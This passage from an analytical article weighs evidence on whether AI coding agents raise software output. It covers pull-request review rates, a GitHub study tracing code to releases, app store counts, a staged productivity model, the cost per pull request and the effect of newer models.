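He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that revert earlier ones fell slightly. This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but both rates are weak measures of it when fewer people read the code as closely as the maintainers in METR's study of benchmark patches did. Counting reverts also misses code that works but is hard to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up briefly but accumulated technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder.

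Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as the use of AI grew, including on pull requests with no sign of AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. The difference may therefore depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat its code.

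In a sample of popular open-source projects, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments.

### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is still only part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from individual lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions for people to use. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that a developer supervises in real time; and agents that work on a task alone and return a pull request. A "commit" in this table is a saved set of related changes, and the effects are those 21 to 30 weeks after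 a developer adopts the tool:

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

The study's best-known figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, come from adding up the effects across the three generations, separately for commits and releases. The figure for releases leaves out agents working alone, which can't release software themselves, so the two figures cover different sets of tools. For supervised agents only, commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%, so the effect on releases is still much smaller.

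Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, so their percentages also don't measure growth in total output. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from supervised agents, while the most active gained 62%.

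The evidence on releases is also more limited. It covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so it misses anyone who released software for the first time with an agent's help. The 20% increase also varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% for GitHub's supervised agent and 0.2% for OpenAI's Codex, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. Different kinds of developers may choose different tools, so this doesn't prove that Claude Code is better at helping people release software.

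To estimate what would have happened without AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. This avoids comparisons with people who secretly use AI, but anything else that made activity grow faster in the later year will count as an effect of the tools. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if all of that rise came from the timing of adoption, it would explain only a small part of the 109% for supervised agents.

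### More apps, but no more users

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the additional software in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. New Android apps had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000.

People did not use more new software as a result. For iPhone and Android, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The download total for Chrome kept falling, as it had before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

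Without a comparison group, these figures show only that the rise in new apps coincided with the spread of agents. Usage may have stayed flat because the additional apps are poor, or because people have no time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps brought users little benefit, but their data can't support that for all software. Someone who builds a tool for a small team may benefit greatly without adding many downloads. Companies' internal software doesn't appear in these stores, and counts of new apps leave out improvements to old ones.

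### Why large gains in coding shrink

Speeding up only part of a job has a limited effect on the whole, as with the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported. This explains much of the drop in gains between code and finished software. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, with 30 spent writing code and 70 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the 30 hours become 6 and the total becomes 76, so the whole job is about 1.3 times as fast (100/76). Even instant coding would make it only 1.4 times as fast (100/70). Dubach, who writes about technology, puts coding at 25–35% of software development, so the same fivefold gain would make the whole job 1.25 to 1.4 times as fast.

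The other 70 hours may also change. If 15 of them go to code review and AI-written code takes twice as long to review, the total rises to 91 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.1. If agents also review the code or write the tests, the total falls. A team that produces code faster than it can review it has to let changes wait, find more reviewers or review less thoroughly. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly handed reviews to machines, but end-to-end times still increased.

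Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. One parameter, θ, is the percentage by which a stage's output grows if it receives 1% more from the stage before. The other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more input can make up for a shortage of human effort. At σ = 0 the two are needed in fixed proportions, and above 1 each can largely replace the other. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. If one stage's output grows by a factor G and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

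(0.75/G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many edited files, and the measured figure was 1.51. If writing code took no time, the formula would give 1.59 times as many edited files. Applying it at each later stage would then give only about 9% more releases.

Supervised agents exceeded the 9% limit, with 20% more releases, probably because they also help people prepare commits and pull requests. The limit therefore depends on how many stages agents can take over, and better agents could raise it. The 9% shouldn't be taken too literally, because Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and it assumes that people never shift effort from coding to later stages. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make such a shift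 by putting more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

Faster coding also changes what people choose to do. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers increased their pull requests by about 86%, more than any other group, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. The count reflects the added code but not any management work the managers gave up to write it.

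### Matching the measure to the question

A manager deciding whether to buy agents and an economist looking for growth need different measures:

| Measure | Question it can answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks fixed in advance | Does AI make this work faster? | Developers withhold tasks or run several agents at once |
| Pull requests | Does a team change its code more often? | People split their work or review it less carefully |
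| Releases | Does more work reach a finished version? | A release may contain very little |
| Downloads and ratings | Do people use more new software? | They miss internal tools and updates to existing apps |
| Profit | Do the gains exceed the costs? | Many other things affect it, often with a delay |

Lines of code are a poor way to answer any of these questions. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish. Adoption surveys are no better. Dubach cites a survey by DX, which measures developer productivity, of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. In it, 92.6% of developers used AI coding tools at least once a month. The survey shows that the tools are popular, but many participants in METR's first trial would also have recommended them, even though developers in that trial took longer with AI.

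None of these studies measured profit, but He and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while monthly pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, or by about 18. If the extra spending produced all of the extra pull requests, each one cost about $45, the price of 18 minutes of a developer's time at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial. Even a modest improvement would be worth that, but the estimate leaves out spending on Cursor and the time people spent directing agents and reviewing their work.

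### Whether newer models still add output

A rise in output over time may come from better models or from people learning to use them. At the company He and colleagues studied, output was still rising at the end of the period, but each new Claude model arrived while people were also using AI more. When they tested for an effect from an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as those for the real releases, so they can't tell from their data how much a better model adds.

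Demirer and colleagues have better evidence. They followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so everyone had used it for about the same time. The effect on commits fell after an initial burst, levelled off, then rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 became available in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no such later rise. The comparison isn't perfect, because agents probably take longer to learn than autocomplete, but the timing suggests that the better model helped.

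This contradicts the claim that real work had stopped benefiting from better models, at least for coding activity up to early 2026. The effect on releases is much less clear, and both datasets end before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra launched.
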